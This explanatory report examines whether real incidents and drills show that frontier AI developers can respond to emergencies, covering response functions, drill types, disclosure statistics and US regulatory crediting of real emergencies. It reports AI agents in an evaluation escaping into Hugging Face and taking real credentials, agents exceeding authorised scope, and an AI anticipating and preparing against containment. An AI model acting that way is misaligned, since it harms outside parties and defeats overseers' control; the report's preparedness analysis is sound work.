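# Real incidents and drills as evidence that frontier AI developers can respond to emergencies

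## What counts as an incident, a drill and response capability

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some problems require them to respond quickly, such as a thief copying a model, a customer using one to mount a cyberattack, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) getting into systems without permission. An auditor, regulator or board member who wants to know whether a developer would cope has two main kinds of evidence: the drills it has run and the real emergencies it has been through.

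Suppose a developer has no drill report, but its staff responded to a real breach by finding the intruder, cancelling the stolen passwords and restoring all systems within two days. This partly shows that the developer can respond to emergencies, perhaps more convincingly than a drill would have. But one breach tests only some of the skills needed, and the next emergency may be very different. Before giving the developer credit, an assessor needs to know which parts of the response its staff actually carried out.

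### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system, or someone using or attacking it, causes harm or breaches a boundary in the real world. The boundary might be a company's network, the permissions an agent works under or the terms a customer agreed to. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm or was stopped in time. For example, an agent's attempt to upload confidential files to an outside server is a near miss if a filter blocks it and an incident if the files arrive.

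Computer security, which supplies most of this vocabulary, defines incidents differently. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an "event" as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login. An "adverse event" is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. They use the statutory definition of an "incident", which is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy.

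The blocked upload could well be an incident under that definition, depending on how "imminently" is read, so two developers with identical histories can publish quite different incident counts. Laws on AI incidents add further definitions. Anyone who receives a count should ask which definition it uses.

### The eight functions of incident response

Incident response covers everything from noticing an incident to learning from it. Nelson and colleagues group this work under three headings, Detect, Respond and Recover, with improvement running alongside. Those headings are too broad to assess a developer against, and eight narrower functions are easier to check.

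| Function | What the responders do | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is wrong | Monitoring staff spot a group of accounts whose requests fit a pattern of malware development |
| Classify | Decide whether it is an incident, of what type and how severe | An engineer rules out a logging fault and rates an agent's unexplained outside traffic as severe |
| Escalate | Bring in more people, or people with more authority | The engineer wakes the executive who can take a model offline |
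| Contain | Stop the harm from spreading | Staff revoke access to the model or roll it back to a version they trust |
| Notify | Tell those affected and the authorities | The developer calls the company whose servers its agent entered |
| Preserve evidence | Keep the record of what happened intact | Investigators secure the logs and note which model version was running |
| Restore | Return to normal service safely | Engineers retrain the model, check it again and reopen access |
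| Review | Work out what to change | Staff write up what failed and correct the response playbook |

A scored opportunity is an occasion, in an incident or a drill, when one of these actions was due and an assessor can mark it as met or missed. Two of the functions are also timed. Detection lag is the time from the start of an incident to the developer's discovery of it. Notification lag is the time from that discovery until the developer tells those affected or the authorities. The last function produces an after-action review, a written account of what went well, what failed and what will change.

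Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation proper, which is adding resources or changing time frames, from "elevation", which is bringing in a higher level of management. The difference matters at an AI company because containment may mean switching off a product that earns much of the revenue, and adding engineers does not give the response team the authority to do that.

The functions don't run in a neat sequence either. NIST's 2012 edition drew them as a circle, with review at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. Some functions also conflict. A team that restores service quickly may lose its chance to watch the attacker, and a team that retrains a misbehaving model without keeping a copy destroys its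 best evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, therefore puts evidence first. It calls for securing the logs, recording the model versions, and keeping observed behaviour separate from anyone's interpretation of it. The proposal is an early sketch with no track record, but its concern about settling on a preferred explanation too soon is reasonable.

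A short summary of a real incident gives an assessor only limited evidence of response capability. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, patched the vulnerabilities and reported the matter to law enforcement. These are clear examples of containment and notification, but they don't show who first noticed the break-in, how long that took or who had the authority to act.

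### Kinds of drill

A drill, or exercise, is a planned rehearsal of incident response against an invented scenario. (American emergency managers use "drill" more narrowly. CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* counts seven types of exercise in US homeland-security doctrine, each either discussion-based or operations-based.)

The cheapest kind of drill is the tabletop exercise. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a format in which staff meet in a classroom and a facilitator presents a scenario and asks what they would do. Nobody touches any equipment. A tabletop can show whether people know their roles, whether two departments each expect the other to phone the regulator, and whether anyone is willing to make a hard decision, but not whether the decision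 would work. Staff might say they would revoke a key, for example, but that could take four hours if the only person with the right permissions is on a plane.

In an operational exercise, people carry out response actions on real or replica systems. Grance and colleagues describe a similar format, the functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated environment. A full-scale functional exercise covers every element of the plan. Operational exercises expose problems such as a missing permission or a backup that won't load. However, a replica cannot reproduce the consequences of acting. Shutting one down upsets no customers, so nobody hesitates as they might with a real system. If the facilitator opens by announcing that an intruder is in the network, the exercise doesn't test detection.

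An unannounced drill fixes some of this, because responders have to notice the signs themselves, work out that they matter and reach a manager who may be asleep. But someone who knows about the drill has to step in before staff call the police or cut off paying customers, so notifying outsiders is usually only simulated.

What a drill shows also depends on who takes part. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise on AI, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia among the participants, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose the scenario, which Axios describes as standard practice. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the exercise lasted four hours, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and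 concentrated on information sharing and on how companies and government would work together. The exercise was useful practice at notifying and coordinating, but it is thin evidence that any one participant could contain an attack on its own models.

Other AI exercises test different people. The research organisation RAND runs "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, in which players act as the US president's senior national-security officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. A developer could send staff to either and learn a good deal, but its own on-call team might still not have rehearsed anything.

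### Plans, drills, records and the capability behind them

Response capability is the ability to carry out incident response well in future emergencies, including kinds that have not yet happened. Nobody can inspect it directly. Written plans, drills and records of past incidents are signs of it, but people can easily mistake them for the capability.

A plan sets out who should do what, but sometimes there is only a promise of one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, credited Anthropic for covering incident procedures but objected that the wording was "we will develop" and did not describe procedures already in place. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.) Conversely, Grance and colleagues allow that an organisation may have an incident-response capability it has never fully written down. A drill shows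 what people did in a planned exercise, while an incident record shows what they did in a real emergency, or at least what someone wrote that they did. Some industries give exercise credit, which lets the response to a real emergency satisfy a duty to hold a drill. This treats the incident record as good enough evidence of the capability, at least for the functions the emergency called on.

Incident reports invite a similar mistake. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief on three activities that people often run together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

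- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is mostly voluntary, it runs in all directions, and it depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
- Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

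In its brief, the Forum places near misses and other early warnings mostly in the first group. It argues that they may matter for safety but fall below the threshold for a formal report, and that voluntary channels handle them better. It also warns regulators against assuming that a duty to report creates an ability to respond.

The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, so its preference for narrow reporting duties, and for deadlines that leave time for analysis, deserves some caution. The distinction is still valid. A developer that files every report on time has given good evidence about only one function, notification. Membership of a sharing scheme is even weaker evidence, since a company can share excellent threat intelligence and have nobody on call at the weekend.

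The Forum's brief defines incident response as beginning once an incident "has been identified", which excludes detection. Under that definition, a developer that learned of its own breach from the victim, three weeks late, could still claim a flawless response. Nelson and colleagues include detection in incident response, and anyone judging a developer should include it too.

### Two meanings of "test"

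A model evaluation tests what an AI model can or will do, such as whether it can break into a practice network, while a drill tests the organisation. People casually call both "safety testing", so a developer with hundreds of pages of evaluation results may sound well rehearsed even if it has never practised shutting a model down. Grance and colleagues addressed a similar confusion in 2006 by reserving "test" for checks on systems and components, such as cutting the power to a server to see what happens, and "exercise" for checks on plans and the people who carry them out.

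An evaluation can become an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. The event became an incident once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and the credentials they took were real. It was not a drill, because a drill needs an invented scenario and a planned rehearsal of the response, and an evaluation that escapes its test environment has neither. The responders' actions that week therefore belong in the incident record.

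A developer could test a model and drill staff at the same time. For example, it might let an agent misbehave inside a sealed replica of its network and time how long the monitoring staff take to notice. The developer ought to report the result about the model separately from the result about the staff.

### Emergencies that ordinary security plans leave out

Most sizable companies have a plan for data breaches. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, concludes that established practices cover data leaks and privacy breaches well enough. Those practices largely don't cover model theft, attacks on a model's integrity, manipulated inputs or misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Several authors disclose that they work for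 firms that sell AI security services, and RAND put the paper through independent peer review. Three kinds of emergency illustrate what an ordinary data-breach plan doesn't cover.

The first is stolen weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. An ordinary plan for data theft will rightly close the security hole and cancel the credentials, but the thief will still have a working copy. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) lists ways a developer can contain harm from a deployed model: blocking users, limiting how often they can query it, disabling features, restricting what they may use it for and, as a last resort, shutting it down. Neilon notes that almost none of these works once the weights are public, and the same reasoning applies to a thief's private copy. This supports the call in *Strengthening Emergency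 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) for governments to help protect weights before they are stolen.

Severe misuse is hard to handle for a different reason. The customer has a valid account, the developer's servers are working normally, and the victim is someone else. NIST's definition of an incident can cover this, since it includes violations of acceptable-use policies, but a security team that watches for intruders may not notice anything wrong. Containment is also less precise. In Neilon's worked example, a hostile group uses a model to help with cyberattacks. If the developer can identify the group's accounts, it blocks them. If it can't, it may have to allow access only to customers it has already vetted, which shuts out many people who did nothing wrong. Someone has to be responsible for that decision, and a data-breach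 plan is unlikely to assign it to anyone.

In another kind of incident, the developer's own AI agent acts outside its authorised scope, possibly using permissions the developer gave it, and may cause damage on another company's network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. Its measures for "Class 0" include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. It also considers a worst case in which an AI system anticipates the containment measures and prepares against them, a possibility that standard plans for server faults don't cover. The developer may also need outside help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that companies renting out computing power can suspend the hardware an agent needs in order to spread, so the response plan should include the provider's emergency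 number.

The ordinary plan is still useful. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to build on the people and procedures they already have for other incidents. The routines for escalating, notifying and keeping evidence should carry over with modest changes, while those for classifying and containing carry over least. The developer that dealt with its stolen passwords last spring has mainly practised escalating, notifying and keeping evidence.

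## What a handled incident proves and what a drill proves

The developer that dealt with its stolen passwords could reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to run a drill as well. Regulators in several other industries accept that argument, with conditions. Both sides have good points, most of which depend on how differently a ready developer and an unready one would behave in the same situation.

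### The case for real incidents

A real incident has consequences that a drill cannot reproduce, and it begins without an announcement. The first sign may be a strange bill from a cloud provider or an email from a stranger, and staff can spend hours unsure whether there is anything to respond to. Because nobody designed the incident, there is no guarantee that staff can resolve it within a working day.

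A real incident also involves real outsiders. A victim may not believe a caller who says an AI agent is on its servers, and the police may take a day to call back. In a drill, colleagues play these parts and usually answer the phone. Serious incidents can also last several nights, far longer than CISA's AI tabletop exercise, and tired staff may hand half-understood notes to the next shift.

Pretending to do small steps in a hospital exercise can hide large gaps that a real incident would expose. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, reviewed 22 published studies of mass-casualty exercises. One lesson they report is that staff should carry out every step for real. Those who only pretend to fetch a cupboard key, or to turn on the water for a decontamination tent, may discover in an emergency that they don't know how.

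A real incident is limited as evidence because nobody designed it as a test. It tests only the response to whatever the attacker happened to do, and the result depends partly on luck. An intruder may get bored and leave, which makes a slow response look adequate, or a team may do everything right and still lose the data. Because everyone present is busy responding, the account often relies on logs and memory. An outside assessor can partly correct for luck by judging the decisions rather than the outcome, but this doesn't help with functions the team never had to use.

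### The case for drills

The organiser of a drill can choose the emergency, and no customer is harmed if the drill goes badly. A developer that has never lost its model weights can rehearse losing them while observers record who decided what and when. It can repeat the scenario a year later with new staff and compare response times.

For the worst emergencies, rehearsal may be the only safe way to practise. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness learned to coordinate partly on the job. With advanced AI, he expects greater harms and less time to respond, which makes that kind of learning "undesirable or infeasible". He is writing about coordination between companies and governments, but the argument applies at least as well to one company's on-call team. A developer needs to show that it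 can respond competently before a catastrophe happens.

However, people often choose the wrong scenario. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks (GCR), notes that many countries ran pandemic exercises before 2020, mostly for influenza. Its preliminary research suggests that this focus may have left them less ready for other viruses. Exercises can also stop too early. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* looked at six countries, where most exercises were tabletops and only Indonesia and Taiwan had run full-scale ones. A common criticism in all six was that most exercises rehearsed early containment and neglected the later phases of a pandemic. An AI drill that ends when somebody revokes the stolen key likewise leaves the later stages of the response unrehearsed.

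A developer may also make the drill easy on purpose by writing its own scenario, picking its best team and grading the result itself. An assessor can counter this by setting the scenario and choosing the date. It is harder to fix a drill's omission of emergencies that its designers failed to imagine, but incident records have a similar gap, since they contain only the kinds of emergency that have already happened.

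### What one good response is worth

Invented numbers can show how much an assessor should learn from an incident or a drill. Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is ready for emergencies, and that a ready developer handles an incident well 90% of the time and an unready one 40% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers.

If 200 developers, half of them ready, each had one incident, 90 of the ready ones and 40 of the unready ones might respond well. A good response would then raise the chance that a developer is ready from 50% to 69% (90 of 130). That is a useful gain from a single incident, but it leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that the developer is unready.

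The calculation assumes that the assessor saw the incident by chance, for instance by drawing it at random from a complete log. Suppose instead that each developer has had five incidents and shows the assessor only one that went well. An unready developer fails all five with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%, so about 92% of unready developers have a good response to show, as do practically all the ready ones. That makes about 192 developers with a good response to show, of which 100 are ready, so seeing one raises the probability that a developer is ready only from 50% to 52%. Even a fully accurate report of the incident would therefore give the assessor almost no evidence of readiness.

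The table compares this with what the assessor would conclude from all five responses. It assumes that the five outcomes are independent for any given level of developer readiness.

| What the assessor sees | How often a ready developer produces it | How often an unready one does | Chance that the developer is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good response, drawn at random | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| One good response, picked by the developer from five | Over 99.9% | 92% | 52% |
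| All five responses, all good | 59% | 1% | 98% |
| All five responses, four good and one bad | 33% | 8% | 81% |
| All five responses, three good and two bad | 7% | 23% | 24% |

A developer with three good responses and two bad ones has a reason to be selective. Disclosing all five would put the probability that it is ready at 24%, while disclosing a single well-chosen case would leave it at 52%. Failures weigh more heavily than successes in this example because a good response, drawn at random, is 2.25 times as likely from a ready developer as from an unready one, while a bad response is six times as likely from an unready developer. A developer with four good responses out of five, however, would raise its probability from 52% to 81% by disclosing all of them. An assessor who knows that five incidents happened but can see only one may therefore wonder about the other four. The 52% figure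 favors the developer because it assumes that silence about those four is uninformative.

A developer can publish an unrepresentative set of incidents without being dishonest. Lawyers may hold back one incident, a victim may ask for confidentiality in another, and the communications team may write up the one that ended well. A public example comes from the police. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and a public inquiry later criticised the emergency response. Greater Manchester Police accepted the findings in a 2022 statement, in which the chief constable said the force was now fundamentally stronger, partly because of "a number of real-life major incident responses since 2017". He may well have been right, but he didn't list the incidents, so a reader can't tell whether he meant all of them or only those that went well.

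Developers can publish drills selectively too. A company that runs ten tabletops and publishes only the best one gives an assessor very little evidence that it is ready. A drill's difficulty also affects how much a pass proves. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that a developer is ready. If ready developers pass an easy, well-announced drill 95% of the time and unready ones pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to 54%. If the drill is hard and unannounced, so that ready developers pass 80% of the time and unready ones 20%, a pass raises it to 80%, more than a randomly chosen real incident would. An assessor should therefore ask how often an unready developer would have done just as well before asking whether the event was real or a drill.

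### Four good responses and no bad ones

A longer clean record is better evidence, but it takes a surprisingly long one to rule out frequent failure. Say a developer has had four incidents, disclosed them all and handled each one well. Its observed failure rate is zero. To find how high the true rate could plausibly be, look for the rate at which four clean responses in a row would happen only 5% of the time. If the failure rate is p, the chance of four good responses is (1 − p)^4, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives

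p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

If a developer has handled all four of its incidents well, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 53%. A developer that mishandled 53% of its incidents would still handle four in a row well about one time in twenty. Four clean incidents therefore can't rule out a failure rate that high by the usual statistical standard, though they don't show that it is likely. The bound is 95% after one clean incident and 26% after ten. Getting it below 10% takes 29 clean incidents in a row, and getting it below 5% takes 59, which is more serious incidents than most assessors will want any developer to have had.

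The earlier method seems to give a much more favorable answer, with four good responses raising the chance of readiness from 50% to 96%. This is because it assumes every developer fails either 10% or 60% of the time, and four successes make the 60% rate unlikely. Real failure rates can be anywhere in between. The calculation leaves out, for example, a developer that handles incidents well half the time, which would still handle four in a row well about 6% of the time.

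Both methods assume that the incidents are independent and that each one had the same chance of going wrong, as will the next emergency. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If all four incidents came from one leaked key in one week and the same engineer dealt with them, they are closer to one incident than to four, and the bound moves back towards 95%. If all four were phishing attacks (attempts to trick staff into giving up passwords), handling them well is weak evidence of how the developer would handle stolen weights.

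Public-health researchers have the same problem. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* observes that large emergencies are so rare that researchers have little scope to test statistically what predicts a good response. Exercises provide more observations, but a team that runs the same scenario ten times gets better at that scenario, so the tenth run adds less evidence than the first. An assessor can also score each required action within an incident separately, though actions by the same people on the same night aren't independent either.

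### What an incident record leaves out

Even a complete and honest log contains only the incidents the developer knows about. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, notices four and handles those four well. Its log shows four successes out of four, although it failed six times at the first function, detection. The log won't show those failures unless an outsider reported them. Worse monitoring makes the log shorter and may well make the record look better. Drills have an advantage because an organiser who plants ten signs of an intrusion can count how many the staff missed.

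This makes raw incident counts hard to interpret. A developer that reports 40 incidents when its rival reports four may be careless about prevention or unusually good at detecting incidents. It may also have ten times as many customers or define "incident" more broadly. Punishing the higher number would encourage developers to look less hard, while rewarding it as evidence of experience could reward carelessness about prevention. An assessor can learn more by asking how the developer found out about each incident. A long list of incidents suggests good detection if the developer's own staff found them, but not if victims reported them.

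Most incidents are mild, and even unready developers can usually handle those, just as they can usually pass easy drills. A trained employee can suspend an abusive account in a few minutes, but withdrawing a flagship model from every customer requires an executive's authority, advice from lawyers, and engineers who may be asleep. A large incident also puts far more work on the same few people, so an arrangement that has handled a hundred small incidents can still fail in a large one. A long record of suspending accounts is therefore weak evidence that a developer could withdraw a model in an emergency.

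Finally, a developer may have changed so much since an incident that the record no longer shows how it would respond now. The engineer who understood the logging system may have left, the company may have replaced its monitoring software, and the new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. An old record can also make an organisation look less prepared than it is. After the Arena attack, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *statement from chief fire officer dave russel on the manchester arena inquiry*, the emergency services set up a dedicated radio channel and placed a fire liaison officer alongside the police duty officer during working hours. Judging the service today on its performance in 2017 would miss both changes. Drill results also go out of date, but a developer can run another drill next month, whereas it can't (and shouldn't) arrange another emergency.

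### Whether exercises predict or improve real performance

So far the case for drills has rested on reasoning. Researchers have studied whether exercises work, mostly in hospitals and the emergency services, but the evidence is more limited than people assume. They need to find out both whether a group that does badly in an exercise also does badly in an emergency and whether taking part in exercises makes people better at handling emergencies.

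Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on real performance "an underdeveloped area of research". Their review looked at how to design exercises well and found 15 usable studies. Ten of these described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality checks.

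The evidence on full-scale exercises is similar. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies selected from 5,488 articles. All 20 were observational, meaning that nobody had assigned responders to exercise or not. The review sorts their results on a scale that trainers often use, which runs from participants' reactions to what they learned, how they behaved on the job and what resulted. Fifteen studies measured learning and seven measured reactions. Only one followed responders into a real emergency, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. Pek and colleagues judge simulation "generally effective" based on the studies' own reports, but they could not combine those reports into a single measure. Only five of the 20 studies reported that the exercise's evaluators had been trained, which is a reason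 to be cautious about relying on exercise scores.

Other reviews are more positive about learning. *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) assessed 31 studies and found gains in critical thinking, knowledge of roles, communication and confidence. Realistic problems and equipment helped, as did enough time to review and correct mistakes. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 articles. Evidence Aid's summary of that review, *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024), reports that it found exercises "an excellent tool" for improving disaster response. But the review also says there is too little research to know whether the methods used to assess exercises are effective, so people could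 learn a great deal from an exercise even if its score means little.

Cybersecurity is closer to the work of an AI developer, but its research on exercises has often focused on teaching. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic literature review of tabletop exercises for incident response, presented at a conference on computer-science education. A tabletop exercise can be a good way to teach incident response without being a good predictor of how a company will handle its next intrusion.

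Some direct evidence suggests that simulated tests of individuals track real ones. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* describes a crossover trial in which the same 25 people took assessments in real practice and in simulation, giving 75 matched pairs. They passed 50% of the real assessments and 42.7% of the simulated ones, and those who passed in real practice scored higher in simulation than those who failed (12.4 against 9.9 on average). This is encouraging, but the trial was small and tested individuals doing familiar work with no adversary. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* concludes that the evidence linking simulation training to patient outcomes such as death and serious illness remains limited, with small samples, single sites and short follow-up.

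#### Two lessons from Manchester

Local health services had held two exercises two months before the Arena bombing, which gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to study how exercises affect a real response. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates was an operational exercise, run in real time, that simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London. They received 86 replies, 79 from Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Thirty-six of the 86 survey respondents had taken part in a recent exercise.

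Those 36 rated their own training significantly higher than the others did (3.61 compared with 3.06, p = 0.001). The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 measures in the main comparison, including how well they thought they had personally responded and how well their organisation had coordinated. When asked directly whether the exercise had made a difference to how they responded, 24 of the 28 Socrates participants said it had, compared with five of the 13 Elsa participants. This fits the idea that operational exercises do more than tabletops, but eight people attended both and the samples are too small to settle it.

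Skryabina and colleagues describe their findings as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. This seems too strong, because the respondents volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and nobody compared how their patients fared. But the survey may also miss some of the benefit, since staff who had skipped the exercises worked alongside colleagues who had attended. One interviewee recalled that those who hadn't attended were glad to be with someone who knew what to do. The interviews also contain specific examples that are hard to dismiss as general goodwill towards the exercises. Managers used a new plan for distributing casualties between hospitals because Exercise Socrates had given them confidence in it. One participant described keeping operating-theatre space free for head injuries, which they had learned to do in the exercise.

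Even so, conditions were close to ideal, because the training had covered a similar scenario in the same city a few weeks before. One participant panicked for a couple of minutes before finding an action card and falling into "training mode", and wasn't sure the training would have worked as well after six months.

In the same attack, by contrast, the police and fire services repeated problems from a drill they had taken part in a year earlier. That drill, Exercise Winchester Accord, was held in May 2016 and included a mock terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry, found that the exercise overwhelmed the force duty officer, the inspector in charge of the early police response. The real attack overburdened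 the duty officer too. Firefighters reached the mock attack an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, and took more than two hours to reach the real one.

Winchester Accord, then, was an accurate forecast. It is one case, and people remember it because the forecast came true, so it can't show how often exercises find the fault that will matter. But it shows that an exercise can find a serious weakness and leave the organisation no safer. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* lists among the inquiry's findings that by 2017 the force knew well that an attack could overwhelm the duty officer and had not taken adequate steps. The force admitted in its 2022 statement that it had failed to act on the lessons of earlier exercises.

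A drill report or an after-action review of a real incident can identify a weakness without showing that the AI developer has fixed it. If a drill finds that only one person can revoke an agent's access, reporting this is good evidence of candour, but the report is poor evidence of readiness until someone gives a second person the permission and tests it. Follow-up is easy to neglect. Of the 22 studies that Ledbury and colleagues reviewed, 13 reported any changes made or planned as a result of the exercise. Some of the other nine may have led to improvements that nobody wrote up, but an assessor can't give credit for those.

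## How other regulated industries credit real emergencies as exercises

Regulators who accept a real emergency in place of a drill have to make sure that someone learns from it and that operators don't claim credit only for the emergencies that went well. Four US regimes handle these problems differently. For the electric grid, hospitals and oil spills, the response to a real emergency can replace a drill. A nuclear plant instead counts its response, good or bad, in its drill score.

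### The electric grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that run the high-voltage power system. Its standard on responding to cyberattacks, *CIP-008-7*, covers the computer systems that matter most to the grid and requires a company to test each of its incident-response plans at least once every 15 calendar months. The test can be a tabletop exercise (or "paper drill"), an operational exercise, or a response to an actual "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". A company that responded to such an incident in January 2026 would have until April 2027 to test the plan it used again.

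NERC's board adopted version 7 of CIP-008 in May 2024, but the document's history records no approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose approval earlier versions needed. Georgoulis (2025) was still teaching version 6 in November 2025, in *CIP-008-6 R2 Incident Response*, a briefing for power companies in Texas. Both versions offer the same three ways to test a plan, so uncertainty about which version is in force makes little difference to whether a real incident counts as an exercise.

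Most attacks on a power company don't qualify as tests of its response plan. Georgoulis explains that an incident is reportable only if it compromised or disrupted a system that keeps the grid reliable, the electronic perimeter around an important system, or the equipment that controls and monitors access to one. A failed attempt doesn't count as a test, but the company must still follow its plan, keep the records and report the attempt by the end of the next calendar day. (It must report a successful attack within an hour of classifying it.) Not counting failed attempts seems right, since an attack that a firewall stops gives the response team little to do.

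The documentation rules are more demanding. Staff must use the written plan during the incident and record any deviations from it. Within 90 days the company must write down the lessons, update the plan and tell everyone with a role in it what has changed. If there were no lessons, the company must record that. Its evidence can be a dated lessons-learned report or a collection of notes, logs and messages, and the company must keep it for three years.

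The record of deviations is especially useful to an assessor. If staff contained an attack by ignoring the plan and phoning a former colleague who knew the system, the incident shows that the staff were resourceful but not that the plan works. Without a record of the deviation, it would appear to show both. NERC treats failing to record deviations as a serious violation, one level below leaving a plan untested for more than 18 months.

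However, the standard has no pass mark. A company that needed three weeks to remove an intruder satisfies the testing requirement just as fully as one that needed three hours. The company itself decides that the incident counts, and the regional body that enforces NERC's standards can check the paperwork later. The credit is therefore good evidence that people used and revised the plan, and fairly weak evidence that they responded well. (The same is true of NERC's tabletop option, which a company can also satisfy with a poor performance.)

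After a qualifying incident, the company doesn't have to drill that plan until the next test is due. A company that suffers one reportable attack a year might never need to hold an exercise, even if all the attacks are alike. If staff roles or technology change in a way the company thinks would affect the plan, it has 60 days to update the document but doesn't have to test the new version early.

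### Hospitals and nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare health-insurance programme, requires participating providers to test their emergency plans through exercises. Inpatient providers, such as hospitals and nursing homes, must run two exercises a year. One must be a full-scale exercise with other local organisations or, if no such exercise is available, a functional exercise at the facility. The other is an "exercise of choice", which can be as simple as a tabletop exercise or a planning workshop. Outpatient providers must run one exercise a year, alternating between the two kinds.

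CMS's *Guidance related to Emergency Preparedness* (2020) explains that a provider may skip its next full-scale or functional exercise if any natural or man-made emergency requires it to activate its emergency plan. The provider must still complete its exercise of choice. CMS revised the memo in 2021 and 2022, and it expired on 1 May 2023. The exemption comes from the regulations that the memo interprets, so the memo's expiry did not by itself end the exemption.

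The provider claims the exemption, and state inspectors check the claim. They ask for written proof that the provider activated its plan, such as alerts to staff, records of patient transfers, meeting minutes or reports from the incident commanders. The provider must also analyse its response and document any changes it makes to the plan. As on the grid, the provider doesn't have to show that its response worked, so a failed response would still qualify.

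CMS has some reason to let a real emergency replace the full-scale exercise rather than the tabletop, since both a real emergency and a full-scale exercise make staff move patients and find equipment. The provider can then use its tabletop for an emergency it hasn't faced. But CMS also allows the tabletop to cover the same emergency. In its memo, CMS suggests that a facility might discuss its own response to COVID-19, including protective equipment and isolation areas. A nursing home could therefore satisfy both requirements in a pandemic year without considering how it would respond to a different emergency, such as a fire.

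#### How COVID-19 strained the exemption

The exemption works well for a tornado, which is over in a day and leaves a provider plenty of time to prepare for its next exercise. But COVID-19 kept some emergency plans active for more than two years, so CMS had to decide whether one long emergency qualified a provider for one exemption or several.

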